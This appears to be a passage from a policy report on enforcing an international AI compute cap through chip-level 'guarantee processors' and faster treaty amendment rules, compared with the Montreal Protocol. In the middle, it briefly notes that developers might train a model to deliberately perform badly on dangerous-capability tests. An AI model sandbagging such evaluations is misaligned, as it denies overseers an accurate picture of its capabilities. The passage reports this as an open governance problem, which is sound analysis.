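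Governments could use guarantee processors only to check one another's claims, or also to enforce rules. Suppose the rules blocked unlicensed training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the parties wanted to lower the limit to 10^23. They would write new firmware, the basic software that controls the device, and either a group of key states or a large majority of all participating states would sign it digitally. Each guarantee processor would check the signatures and install the update. If the rules required an update every three months, any chip that missed one would stop working. The new limit could therefore reach every participating data centre within about three months, without a new treaty.

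The proposal could also make promises harder to break. A government can withdraw from an ordinary treaty and tell its companies to start training the next day. Under this plan, it would still own the chips after withdrawing, but they would keep blocking banned training runs. Petrie and colleagues expect this to reassure smaller states.

They acknowledge that making enclosures that resist a determined government could take several years, and that early versions might have weaker security and simpler rules. Every participating state would need to trust the factories as well as the design, so inspectors would have to monitor production and take sample chips apart. Chips without the mechanism would remain in circulation, and a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave the agreement by making more of them. The system could therefore govern only the most compute-intensive AI projects.

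A guarantee processor also can't detect how someone will use a result. A model that looks for flaws in software does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or attack them. The processor could require a dangerous-capability test during training, but developers might deliberately train a model to do badly on it, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. They also acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be abused. Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule.

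They think an agreement could hold if a government that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory would not be much more than 1.5 times as valuable as keeping the agreement. A simplified calculation suggests that these figures leave little margin. If a government values the agreement at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping it. A government slightly more confident of winning would break the agreement, while one that considered catastrophe much worse than defeat would keep it.

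They hoped that US export rules from January 2025 would create demand for more secure chips, but the Trump administration dropped those rules in May 2025. Buyers still want to protect their models from theft, so some of the technology may arrive anyway.

Drafters would also have to decide what happens when governments can't agree on an update. If the chips stop working without one, a state with a veto could threaten to shut down data centres around the world. If the chips keep running under the old rules, that state can keep the old limit in place, as it could under an ordinary treaty. The second option is much safer, but updatable chips would then speed up only the changes that the key states had already accepted.

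### Speed against consent

| Change | Whose agreement it needs | Whom it binds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol: stricter limit on a listed chemical | Two-thirds of votes, with a majority in both groups, if consensus fails | Every party | About a year |
| Montreal Protocol: new chemical | Two-thirds of votes if consensus fails, then ratification | States that ratify | Two years or more |
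| Test-ban treaty: taking effect | All 44 named states | Nobody until all 44 ratify | Thirty years so far |
| Conventional weapons: new protocol | Consensus, then ratification | States that ratify | Over a decade so far for autonomous weapons |
| AI convention: amendment | Every party | Every party | Until the slowest party accepts |
| Updatable chips (proposed) | Key states or a large majority | Every chip with the mechanism | About three months |

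AI improves so fast that even a year is a long time to wait for a treaty to be extended, which is a good reason to want a rule at least as fast as the Montreal Protocol's. But a fast rule causes problems at home as well as abroad, because a parliament that ratified one limit may object when foreign governments vote for a stricter one.

In 2006 a US federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide, partly because it doubted that an international body could make American law. The parties' stricter limits on chemicals caused less trouble, because Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency in advance to match them. Parliaments that ratify an AI treaty could likewise pass a law letting regulators adopt later changes to the threshold.

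Governments would accept majority votes more easily if the treaty limited what a vote could change. For example, the treaty might let two-thirds of the parties lower the compute cap, but by no more than two-thirds in any year. Each parliament would then know the worst case when it ratified. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, however, the cap would weaken even if the parties made the largest permitted cut every year.

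The cap could also fall by a set proportion every year unless the parties vote to stop it. A government could then no longer keep the cap high by refusing to agree to anything. This seems better suited to AI than a treaty in which every reduction needs a new decision. But governments that want room for their developers would probably demand a higher starting cap in return.

None of this would force the United States or China to accept a limit it seriously opposed. Two-thirds of the parties could outvote the United States, but it could refuse to comply or leave the treaty, and the others have far fewer computer chips to withhold than it does. Majority voting is more useful when both countries want a change and a smaller state is blocking it.

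Under the emergency power in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a tighter threshold applies before the United States and China have agreed to it. They then have thirty days to approve it. That is a short time for two governments to examine a technical danger, so their officials would need to be in regular contact before the emergency began.
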